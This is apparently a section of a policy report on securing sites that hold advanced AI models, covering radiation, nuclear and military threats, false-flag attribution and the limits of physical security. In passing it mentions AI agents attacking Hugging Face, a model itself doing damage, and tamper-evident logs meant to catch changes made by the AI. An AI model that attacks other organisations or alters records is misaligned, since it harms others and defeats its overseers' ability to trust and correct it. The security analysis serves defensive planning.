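### Would radiation damage the chips?

People would have to leave a contaminated hall long before its processors failed. The best evidence comes from Google, which hopes to run AI on satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, put one of the company's AI processors and its host computer in a beam of protons. The table converts their results to grays, the unit of absorbed radiation, and sets them beside figures from Goiânia. (For gamma rays, a gray and a sievert are roughly the same.)

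| Dose in grays | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Predicted first-year dose at which officials in Goiânia considered a clean-up |
| 0.17 | Average dose between silent calculation errors in the processor |
| 4.5 to over 6 | Estimated doses of the four people who died |
| 20 | Irregularities begin in the processor's memory |
| 150 | Highest dose tested, with no permanent failure |

At 0.005 grays a year, the memory would take 4,000 years to reach 20 grays. The worst spots in Goiânia gave up to 1 sievert an hour at one metre. At that rate, the memory would reach 20 grays in 20 hours, and a person would receive a fatal dose in about five. Machines close to a strong source could therefore fail if nobody moved the source, but only in a small part of a large hall.

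The silent errors are more troubling, because the computer carries on with a wrong number. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the rate they expect in orbit probably acceptable for answering questions, but say its effect on training needs further study. Protons flip bits much more readily than gamma rays from caesium do, so the real error rate in a contaminated hall should be lower. A digital fingerprint would expose corrupted weights in a finished model, but a silent error in an emulation could become part of its memory.

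Stored copies are even safer. Radiation at these doses hardly affects magnetic tapes and disks. Flash drives are more sensitive because they store data as trapped electric charge, which radiation can release. The circuits of any drive can also fail before its data is damaged. Keeping one copy on tape in a vault away from the hall would avoid most of these problems.

If contamination kept everyone out of the hall, nobody could repair broken parts, as on a satellite. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends error-correcting memory, duplicating critical calculations and saving progress regularly, all of which a data centre could do. Staff could also work from a second control room some distance away, but an air-gapped site would need a dedicated cable to it, and guards would have to protect the cable's whole length.

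### Sites beside a nuclear reactor

A reactor could supply an AI site for more than a year without refuelling, so the site wouldn't depend on a gas pipeline. Amentum's plan for Savannah River, for example, includes nuclear power at a later stage. But a reactor would also put a large amount of radioactive material next to the site, and after shutting down it needs outside electricity to cool its fuel, which keeps producing heat. In a long blackout the reactor and the computers might need the same diesel, and the reactor would have to get it first.

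The precedent for military danger is the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Russian troops seized it on 4 March 2022, after fighting that set a training building on fire. Ukrainian staff kept running it under armed occupation. By September 2022 all six reactors had stopped supplying the grid. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 emptied the reservoir that had fed the plant's cooling pond. In autumn 2025 the plant lost all outside power for the tenth time since the invasion and relied on diesel generators for a month.

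No major release of radiation occurred in those years, partly because the reactors were shut down and their fuel had cooled. A plant running at full power to supply an AI site would have a much smaller safety margin. If it released radiation, officials might evacuate the AI staff even if nobody had attacked the computers.

Zaporizhzhia also showed that troops inside a nuclear plant are hard to dislodge, because their opponents can't bombard them without endangering the reactors. An army that captured an AI site beside a reactor would gain the same protection. The danger might deter an attack in the first place, but the legal protection is limited. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations and on military targets near them, with exceptions for plants that directly support military operations. A government that built a military AI project beside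 a reactor would also be ignoring the protocol's request that states avoid putting military targets there.

If the owner wants nuclear power, it would be better to put the reactor some distance from the site and protect the power line between them. The line is easier to cut, but also much easier to repair.

### Should planners include a nuclear attack?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and any that used one on another nuclear power could expect severe retaliation. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A state that wants to delay an AI project also has cheaper tools, such as drones, malware and bribery. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal that rivals will deter each other's bids for AI dominance, relies on threats of sabotage.

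The opposing argument is that superintelligence might be worth more to a rival than any earlier weapon. In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether the race could tempt states into war, either to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival. The threat of retaliation usually deters states because they have something to lose, but it may not deter leaders who believe that a rival's AI will permanently subjugate their country anyway.

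A simple comparison shows how much they would have to believe. An attack makes sense to them only if

S × P × L > Q × R

where S is the chance that the attack stops the rival's project, P the chance that the project would otherwise subject them, L the loss from subjection, Q the chance of nuclear retaliation and R the loss from it. Suppose S and P are both 0.5 and Q is 0.9. The attack then makes sense only if they consider subjection at least 3.6 times as bad as nuclear retaliation, which few leaders would. If they think retaliation unlikely, with Q at 0.2, subjection need only be 0.8 times as bad.

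Nobody knows these numbers, but the comparison shows where a defender can act. Hidden copies and a second site lower S. If S fell to 0.1, with Q back at 0.9, subjection would have to be 18 times as bad. A remote, thinly staffed site might lower Q, because an attacker might think a government wouldn't start a nuclear war over so few deaths.

Experts also disagree about how advanced AI would affect the threat of retaliation. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most mental work, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities more widely available. If an AI could find a rival's submarines or intercept its missiles, the rival might feel pressure to act before its weapons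 became ineffective. Otherwise, the rival would keep its deterrent and have much less reason to act early.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks to stop it. Restraint seems likelier while a project's progress is unclear, but it would weaken if the owner announced that superintelligence was months away.

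A private operator can reasonably leave nuclear attack out of its design basis threat, as American reactor owners do with attacks by enemy states. The government behind the site has to plan for it, and should assume that one nuclear weapon will destroy the halls and spend its money on distant copies and a place to run them. The operator should plan for radiological attack, because the attackers might not be a state, and because detectors, filters and agreed limits are affordable.

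## How would a false-flag attack work, and could investigators see through it?

A threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if he expects the victim to identify him. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders. An attacker may try to prevent it with a false flag, an operation designed to put the blame on someone else.

"False flag" is a loose term that, at a secret AI site, could mean an attacker posing as another state or group, a recruiter hiding whom he serves, or a government staging or misreporting an attack on its own property. An accident can also look like an attack without anyone lying. Investigators should consider all four possibilities from the start, because methods that expose a foreign impostor may not work on a dishonest owner, who controls most of the evidence.

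### Attackers in disguise

On the night of 8 April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for several hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Their claim was believable because jihadists had murdered staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier. By June, French investigators suspected a Russian group known as APT28. The French government formally blamed Russian military intelligence in April 2025.

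That disguise was little more than a name and some slogans. The hackers who attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018 went further and built a false clue into their malware, Olympic Destroyer. It shut down the Games' display monitors, Wi-Fi and website, according to ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018). Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports that analysts variously suspected Russia, China and North Korea.

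The security company Kaspersky examined the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a finished program. It lists the tools that the programmer used and how many pieces each one produced. In the part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files, this header was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. SecurityWeek reports that no other file in Kaspersky's database had the same header.

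But the header didn't match the program. It listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from 1998, while the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. When Kaspersky's analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. The attackers must have copied theirs from a Lazarus file. About 100 minutes after striking hotels near the Games, they apparently built another copy that shut computers down without the original's one-hour delay, but they forgot to fake that copy's header.

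Exposing the forgery didn't reveal who was behind it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left that question open, but noted that Sofacy, also known as APT28, had used some of the same methods before. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. They belonged to a different unit from the one it had linked to APT28, so Kaspersky's hint seems to have pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit. Kaspersky is a Russian company, which makes its finding of a forgery more convincing, because clearing North Korea made Russia a likelier suspect.

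An attacker who can use another group's real tools doesn't have to forge evidence. In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that Turla, a group it suspects is based in Russia, was using two pieces of malware called Neuron and Nautilus. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) added that the tools were very likely Iranian, and that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know Turla was using them. Turla had broken into an Iranian group's computers and copied its files, lists of victims and a record of what its operators typed. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors it could take over. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* describes this as probably the first publicly known case of one state-backed group hijacking another's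 attack network.

A victim who found an Iranian tool controlled from an Iranian server would reasonably have blamed Iran. Studying the tool wouldn't have helped, because it really was Iranian. Investigators worked out what had happened by comparing many victims. On some machines, an address linked to Iran had installed the tool, and one linked to Turla had connected to it later. (Turla's aim was to collect intelligence, so any blame on Iran may have been only a useful side effect.) A secret AI site might be its attacker's only victim, which would leave investigators with no other victims to compare.

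### How attribution works

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe three levels of investigation. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in and what the software did. Others ask what kind of organisation could have prepared such an attack. Senior officials then decide who was responsible and why. Certainty usually falls from one level to the next, because logs can show how an intruder got in but rarely reveal the motive.

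Some technical traces come from attackers' habits. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers whose control servers were active during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake both working hours and language. AI has since made language even easier to fake, because a hacker who speaks no Persian can now fill a program with idiomatic Persian comments. Resources are much harder to fake. Stuxnet's makers, for example, needed centrifuges like Iran's to test it on, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

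Other evidence comes from outside the victim's network. In 1998 American officials discovered that spies had entered computers at the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators supplemented the logs with intercepted communications and reports from human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Together, this evidence let them blame the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Private companies have few such sources, so an AI site would benefit from ties to a government.

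Motive is useful for listing suspects but poor for choosing between them, since anyone planning a false flag would try to frame somebody with an obvious motive. Investigators also tend to find the culprit they expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials tracing an attack to local Shia activists, then assuming without enough evidence that Iran gave the orders. At an AI site, nearly everyone would expect the rival state to be the culprit. If the stakes are high enough, a second team can repeat the investigation from the beginning, which is slow but probably the best protection against this bias.

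Physical attacks leave different evidence from cyber-attacks. Soldiers wear uniforms, and aircraft have recognisable shapes and flight paths. Rid and Buchanan point out that Syria could identify Israeli F-15s without knowing who was flying them. After a cyber-attack, investigators sometimes have to find an individual before they can name the organisation. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online nickname "cpyy" to a man's name, then found his photo album and used pictures of his office to link him to a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

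Debris and direction of flight can also expose a false claim. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants, and the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. Less than four months later, United Nations experts reported that the weapons had come from roughly the north, although Yemen is to the south, and that they lacked the range to have come from Houthi territory. Small drones are harder to trace because attackers can launch them close to the target, as Ukraine did in June 2025 from lorries deep inside Russia. Investigators can then use the flight path to work out where the lorry was parked, but not who sent it.

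Governments can attribute an attack privately long before they do so publicly. Unnamed American officials blamed Russia about two weeks after the Olympic attack, but criminal charges came 32 months after it. NCSC published its finding about the Iranian tools 23 months after its first warning. Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution gets worse when investigators have less time or face a more careful attacker, though even skilled attackers reliably make mistakes.

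### When a clue names the wrong state

Suppose investigators initially put the chance that state A attacked the site at 60%, state B at 10%, and everyone else together at 30%. They then find a clue pointing to B, such as a tool that B's hackers often use. To weigh the clue, they estimate how likely each suspect would have been to leave it if they had carried out the attack. They put this at 30% for B, which might have left it through carelessness, 20% for A, which has a history of framing B, and 5% for everyone else.

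Bayes's rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, then divides by the total:

A: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.120

B: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030

Others: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

The total is 0.165, so the new probabilities are about 73% for A (0.120 ÷ 0.165), 18% for B and 9% for the others, which means the clue implicating B has increased suspicion of A.

The clue favours B over A, since A was six times as likely as B before the clue and is only four times as likely now. But it makes everyone else so much less likely that A's probability rises too. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

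| Assumptions | A | B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| A would rarely frame B (0.02 instead of 0.2) | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| Initial suspicion of 20% on A, 10% on B and 70% on others | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| As above, but analysts prove that somebody forged the clue | 88% | 1% | 11% |

(The last row assumes that A and the others could have left the clue only by forging it, and that B would forge its own mark with a chance of 0.01.)

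Whether A or B looks guilty depends on how likely A is to frame B, which nobody can measure. An investigator who thinks A is cunning enough can treat any evidence against B as further evidence against A, so no clue will change his mind. One remedy is for several analysts to write down their estimates separately before they see the evidence. They should also list an accident as a possible cause, because the calculation only compares the causes on their list.

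### Recruiters who hide whom they serve

A spy can pose as an ally of whatever cause an employee believes in, including slower AI progress. An engineer who would never help a rival state might give documents to someone who claims to belong to a campaign group, or delay a training run at that person's request. The rival state gets the documents or the delay, and the campaign group takes the blame if the engineer is caught.

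Experienced people can be fooled about who is recruiting them. In 2009 the American scientist Stewart Nozette, who had held high security clearances, agreed to sell secrets to an FBI employee he took for an Israeli intelligence officer. He was later sentenced to 13 years. A recruited insider may therefore confess honestly and still name the wrong employer. Investigators have to trace the payments and messages to learn who the insider was working for.

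Treating worry about AI as a sign of disloyalty would be a mistake, because unfair suspicion might push some of the site's employees toward a stranger who seems to listen. A rule against giving secret material to any outsider protects the site whoever the outsider claims to be.

An emulation would be much easier to fool. Someone running a stolen copy controls everything it sees and hears, so he could tell it that its own government had rescued it and now needed a full account of what it knew.

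### Governments that stage attacks on themselves

In August 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of Nazi Germany's security police, ordered the SS officer Alfred Naujocks to fake a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border. Naujocks described the order in a sworn statement, which is in the Nuremberg trial transcript on the history site PHDN (1945). Heydrich phoned him the code word at noon on 31 August, and the attack took place at eight that evening. The SS supplied a prisoner, code-named "Canned Goods", to leave at the station as a dead attacker. *Gleiwitz incident* reports that Germans in Polish uniforms seized the station and broadcast a short anti-German message in Polish. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

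Much of what historians know about Gleiwitz comes from Naujocks. He had reason to blame his superiors, but he also confessed his own part, so his account is fairly strong evidence. The deception achieved little abroad, since Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September.

American officers proposed something similar in *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1962), which lists ways to create a pretext for invading the island. According to the National Security Archive (2001), they wrote it as the main part of a plan called Operation Northwoods, at the request of Edward Lansdale, who ran a secret programme against Fidel Castro. Several of the ideas involved attacking America's own base at Guantánamo Bay. Friendly Cubans in uniform would climb the fence and storm the base, while others burned aircraft and blew up ammunition inside. The officers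 also suggested sinking a ship near the harbour and holding funerals for invented victims.

Some of these schemes relied on honest witnesses. In one, a pilot would radio that Cuban fighters had hit him, then land secretly at another base while a boat scattered aircraft parts at sea. The other pilots in his group would return with "a true story as far as they knew". In another, an empty drone would replace a chartered airliner, send a distress call over Cuba and explode. Foreign radio stations would then report the attack, so the US government wouldn't have to persuade anyone itself. Investigators who only checked whether the witnesses were sincere would have missed both deceptions.

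President Kennedy rejected the plan, and nobody carried it out, according to The Black Vault's *Operation Northwoods*. Northwoods shows that senior officers were willing to propose such a plan and that a president refused. People sometimes cite it as evidence that governments staged later attacks. It can reasonably raise the starting probability a little, but anyone who claims that a particular attack was staged still needs evidence about that attack, such as an order, a participant's account, or damage that the official story can't explain. Showing that the government benefited isn't enough, because governments often benefit from real attacks too.

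Officials can also misreport an event without staging anything. On 4 August 1964, American warships in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats, and American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day. In 2005 the National Security Agency released a study by its historian Robert Hanyok, who concluded that no attack had happened that night and that the agency had passed on its intercepts selectively.

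The managers of an AI project might be tempted in the same way. If their own mistake ruined a model, or the model itself did the damage, blaming foreign hackers could be much less embarrassing. Investigators should therefore report to somebody outside the project.

### Accidents that look like attacks

The Northwoods planners called one of their ideas a "Remember the Maine" incident, after an American battleship that exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 men. A naval inquiry decided that a mine had sunk the *Maine* but did not establish who had laid it. Within ten weeks of the explosion, the United States was at war with Spain. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in the ship's coal store had probably caused the explosion, though some experts still disagree.

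A smaller case is closer to the work of an AI site. In November 2011 a water pump in Illinois burned out, and a state intelligence centre blamed hackers because someone had logged in to the controls from Russia five months earlier. Federal investigators found no sign of an attack. The login belonged to a contractor who had helped the utility while on holiday in Russia. Nobody had phoned him, though he could have explained the login.

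Large AI training runs are often interrupted. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 processors, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per processor, a gigawatt site with 500,000 processors would have an interruption about every six minutes. A saboteur could pass off an attack as one of these faults, and a week with unusually many faults could easily be mistaken for sabotage.

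A training run can also continue while the model stops improving, which is harder to notice than an interruption. The cause may be bad data, a wrong setting, a software bug or a faulty chip. Engineers can narrow this down by restoring a copy saved before the trouble began and repeating the run on different machines. They should check the data and code if the failure returns, and suspect the original machines if it doesn't. They can't determine from either result whether somebody caused the fault on purpose, so they would also have to find out who changed the data or handled the hardware.

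Investigators can prove there was an intruder and still not know whether he meant to do the damage. Rid and Buchanan note that a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident by someone only exploring the network. A spy at an AI site might stop the cooling by mistake.

### Secrecy and haste

A secret site would make attribution harder for almost everyone. Several companies helped explain Stuxnet and Olympic Destroyer because they could examine the malware and check each other's work. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details improves both the attribution and its credibility. But an AI site couldn't publish its logs without revealing how its networks are arranged. Publication also warns the intruder. The operators of one spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. If a government said only that its secret evidence pointed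 to a rival, other states would have to trust its word even though it had an interest in the answer.

The government could instead let investigators from allied countries examine the evidence in private. The site can prepare for this by sending a digital fingerprint of each day's logs to an independent office. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the logs' contents, but it would expose later changes, even those made by the government or the AI. It can't expose an entry that was false when the computer recorded it, so the site also needs some instruments that its main computers can't control.

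Leaders may act before investigators identify the attacker. If a rival seems close to superintelligence and the site has just lost its best model, they may feel that they have days to respond, while a sound attribution could take months. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the source was at first unknown, and a government that had immediately blamed a foreign state would have been wrong. Staff can restore the model and close the breach before anyone knows who was responsible, but leaders can't justify retaliation until they know. Leaders should ask investigators how likely it is that a suspect was responsible and what evidence would change that estimate, because a name alone doesn't show how uncertain the finding is.

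Restarting the machines quickly may also destroy evidence. Staff should first copy the contents of the machines' memory and set aside any suspicious hardware, so the site needs spares. At a site with an emulation, the evidence may include the emulated person's memories. Searching them without consent could be a serious wrong. Questioning the emulation may not reveal what happened, because if the attacker edited its memories, it could sincerely describe an event that never happened.

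## Why can physical security not be made absolute?

Physical security would be absolute if no attacker, however strong, could ever steal, alter or destroy what the site holds. The argument that no site can achieve this has six premises:

1. A working site has to let in people, power, parts and data, and let heat out.
2. Barriers delay attackers only for a limited time.
3. Guards prepare for an attack of limited strength, and a real one may be stronger.
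4. Layers of protection can fail from the same cause.
5. Nobody can rehearse the worst attacks.
6. The state that guards the site can also seize it.

Each is worth testing, because planners can do something about some of them and very little about others.

### Openings and delay

A model has to run to be useful, and an emulation has to run for the person to have any life. An owner therefore can't rely on erasing every copy, which would make theft impossible, or on sealing a single drive in concrete, which would be almost as safe from thieves.

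Designers can't completely seal the protected rooms and still let the machines run. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues specifies two interlocking doors at every entrance to these rooms so that nobody can slip in behind an employee, but the walls still need openings for air, power and fire-suppression pipes. Designers can only reduce the number of openings and guard those that remain.

Thiergart and colleagues also follow government rules on how fast guards must respond to an alarm. Guards have 5 minutes if secret material is lying open in the room, and 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. The extra time presumably reflects how long the containers should resist a break-in.

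A wall that lasted ten minutes would be as good as one that lasted forever if the guards always arrived in time and always won, so limited delay alone doesn't prove that attackers can win. Whether the guards win depends on who attacks.

### Stronger attackers

Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a guard force that is very effective against three well-trained attackers may be hopelessly weak against ten. He considers the choice of a design basis threat inevitably political, because it balances what operators pay against the risk that society accepts. American regulators raised the threat for power reactors in April 2003. The new version is secret, but the attacking force it assumed was reportedly still far smaller than the four teams of hijackers who attacked on 11 September 2001.

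Even a rich government that planned for the strongest attacker in existence couldn't protect the site from a rival's nuclear missiles, though its defenses might stop criminals and perhaps commandos. A rival who learned how many guards the site had could send a larger force. RAND also assumes that security experts don't yet know about some methods of attack.

### Eight layers and one shared cause

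Designers usually respond by adding layers, and RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for eight independent ones. If each layer fails 10% of the time and the failures really are independent, all eight would fail together in one of every 100 million attempts (0.1⁸), which would be absolute security for any practical purpose.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a bribed security chief, defeats every layer at once. The chance that an attack succeeds becomes:

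0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁸ ≈ 1%

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | With a 1% shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.000001% |

When a single cause can defeat every layer of security, going from four layers to eight barely reduces the risk, whereas halving the chance of that shared cause would halve it. An owner who claims a risk of one in 100 million therefore has to show that shared causes are at least that rare. Testing this to 95% confidence would take about 300 million trial attacks without a shared failure.

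*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) lists this problem first among the reasons why redundancy can protect less than expected. The DC-10 airliner, for example, had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. In 1989 the tail engine of one DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the damage disabled all three systems.

### The intrusion at Y-12

Y-12 is a plant in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It had long been known as one of the most secure facilities in the country, and in 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. Before dawn on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium, according to *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012).

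The official account is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nearly everything that should have happened next went wrong. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. A movable camera showed the activists, but the officer operating it didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard the activists hammering on the building and assumed they were maintenance workers, who often turned up in the dark without warning. The first officer to reach the activists noticed them only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks.

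The many failures that night had common causes. Y-12 was installing a new alarm system, and managers had taken maintenance workers off repairs to help, so broken equipment took longer to fix. The new system was also more sensitive but still used the old sensors and wiring. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). A senior official thought that false alarms may have helped make the guards complacent. If so, the security upgrade had weakened both the cameras and the guards.

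Budget and management problems also affected several layers. Because of planned budget cuts, the guard contractor had ended nightly interior patrols and reduced the number of roving patrols. One company ran the security equipment and another employed the guards. Officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

The activists didn't get into the building, and the inquiry doesn't show that armed thieves would have. Its findings are strong evidence that alarms, cameras and guards can fail together, but they provide much less evidence about the thick walls around the uranium.

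Y-12 finished the new system in 2013 at a cost of more than $50 million. Between May 2012 and July 2014, false and nuisance alarms still made up over 35% of the alarms that operators handled in an average month. Before the changeover, users had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical to how the system worked. Project managers put off dealing with them, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings. An internal review put the cost of meeting all the site's security needs at about $300 million, though officials later said the true cost was unknown.

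### Would more guards help?

Extra guards can make a site less safe, as the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). A new guard may be a traitor who can disable the others. Guards may also slack off because they expect their colleagues to be watching, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan tested these three ideas in a computer simulation, which supported two of them. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

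Bunn accepts the warning but shows that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. If each extra guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by only 5% of its current value, six guards are over 99% effective. Bunn knew of no public data on which assumption is closer to the truth.

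He also gives reasons why a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if they expected to win. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but would matter much less among twenty. More guards may therefore be worth having, but planners shouldn't count each one as an independent layer.

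### Attacks nobody can rehearse

American nuclear power plants face a mock attack about once every three years, with both sides using laser guns, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Before September 2001, the tests took place about once every eight years, and referees had to judge who had shouted "Bang!" first. Bunn thinks such tests are enormously valuable for finding weaknesses. But the guards know when the test is taking place and that nobody is trying to kill them.

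Guards may sometimes see a test before they take it. After the Y-12 intrusion, an inspector found a test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. Assessments can also be too narrow. One in May 2012, two months before the intrusion, found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. This was a reasonable finding about the alarms, but the assessors hadn't examined the rest of the site's security.

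Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes much harder tests, in which American intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command would attack important AI systems every three months. The attackers would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details. These exercises would find many weaknesses that a mock gunfight misses. But testers can't detonate a nuclear weapon over the site, overthrow the government, or practise against a superintelligence before one exists.

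The lack of a full rehearsal doesn't mean that the defence would fail. It means that nobody can honestly promise that it would work.

### Guards who take the site

A site could resist its own government only if its guards could defeat the army. Whoever commanded those guards could seize the site, and a second force to watch them would create the same problem.

Splitting the restart key among outsiders makes a seized site less useful, but it might not be enough. If a court and an allied government each held a part, a government that had broken the law to seize the site might also threaten its own judges, and the ally might refuse to help even a legitimate successor. Spending more on guards doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse.

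### Sites that have never failed

Some sites have no known breach, including Fort Knox, which has held much of the United States' gold since 1937. But stealing a useful amount of gold means moving tonnes of metal, whereas a model's weights fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. A clean record is also weaker evidence of security against spies, because most advanced hacking groups go undetected for years, according to RAND.

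Even an accurate record of success can mislead. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that events with a low probability on any one day become highly probable over time. If the daily chance of a breach is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of such sites would have no breach in that time, and their managers might think they had solved the problem.

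Formal proof gives stronger assurance for small components. In 2009, researchers proved that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. The work took roughly 20 person-years. Nevo notes that leading AI laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines. At the same rate, proving a billion lines correct would take over 2 million person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, and a site can put its most critical functions into much smaller programs. However, proofs about software don't prevent physical attacks, such as using explosives to get through a door that the software controls.

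Physical security deters and delays attackers even though it cannot be made absolute. A layer that stops nine attacks in ten is well worth having.

### How many copies?

Most security layers help against both theft and destruction, but spare copies protect against destruction while making theft more likely. Suppose that, in a given year, each site has a 10% chance of destruction and a 2% chance of theft, independently of the others. With three copies at three sites, the chance that all three are destroyed is 0.1³, or 0.1%, and the chance that thieves get at least one is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

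| Copies | Chance of losing all | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |

The best number of copies depends on how bad total loss is compared with theft. A second copy cuts the chance of total loss by 9 percentage points and adds about 2 points to the chance of theft, so it is worthwhile if total loss is at least about a fifth as bad as theft. A third copy cuts the chance of total loss by only 0.9 points and adds 1.9 points to the chance of theft, so it is worthwhile only if total loss is at least twice as bad as theft.

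Developers can probably retrain a lost model but can't recover a stolen one, so the owner may consider theft more than about five times as bad as total loss. If so, a single copy is best on these numbers, unless a close race would make the delay from retraining too harmful.

A second copy is much easier to justify for an emulation than for a superintelligence, because losing every copy of an emulation might be a death. Capture could be even worse for that person, however. The emulation may prefer one risk to the other, so its keepers should ask. They should also keep the spare paused, because a second running copy would soon have its own experiences and might count as a second person.

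RAND and the SL5 draft both lean toward preventing theft over preventing loss. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a route for thieves, and recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places. From SL3 upward, no more than 20 people should be able to make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. At SL5, the owner also has no backup way to recover a lost encryption key, so losing the key would mean losing the weights permanently.

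The SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to one facility, so one successful attack on the building could stop everything the enclave does. But the draft doesn't limit the owner to one enclave, so staff could carry a second copy to another enclave on encrypted disks. For an emulation, they would have to do this regularly, because the backup would lack anything the emulation had experienced since the last update.

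Splitting an encryption key makes it easier to protect stored copies against both theft and destruction. A method known since 1979 divides a key into three pieces so that any two restore it and one alone reveals nothing. Suppose the owner keeps an encrypted backup and one piece of the key at each of three additional sites. Thieves would have to rob two of these sites to read a backup, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. The owner would lose the backups only if attackers destroyed at least two of the sites, a chance of 2.8%. With one running copy at the main site as well, the owner has about a 0.3% chance of losing everything and a 2.1% chance of theft. The chance of theft is barely higher than with a single copy, and most of it comes from the running copy, which the machines have to decrypt to use.

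These figures hold only if the sites are independent. If there were a 1% chance that a war would destroy every site, the chance of losing everything would be at least 1%, however many copies the owner kept. Using the same administrators at every site would similarly limit how far the chance of theft could fall.

### What to do with the risk that remains

Planners can accept the remaining risk, spread it, or decline to build the site.

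If a government accepts the risk, a named official should write down how large it is and when the decision expires. At Y-12, officials tolerated broken equipment as long as the contractor had a temporary substitute, such as sending an officer to look when an alarm went off. One official said some equipment might never be repaired because of cost, which would make the substitute permanent. An expiry date would force somebody to decide again. It would also remind officials that risks accumulate. A 2% chance of theft each year amounts to about an 18% chance over ten years.

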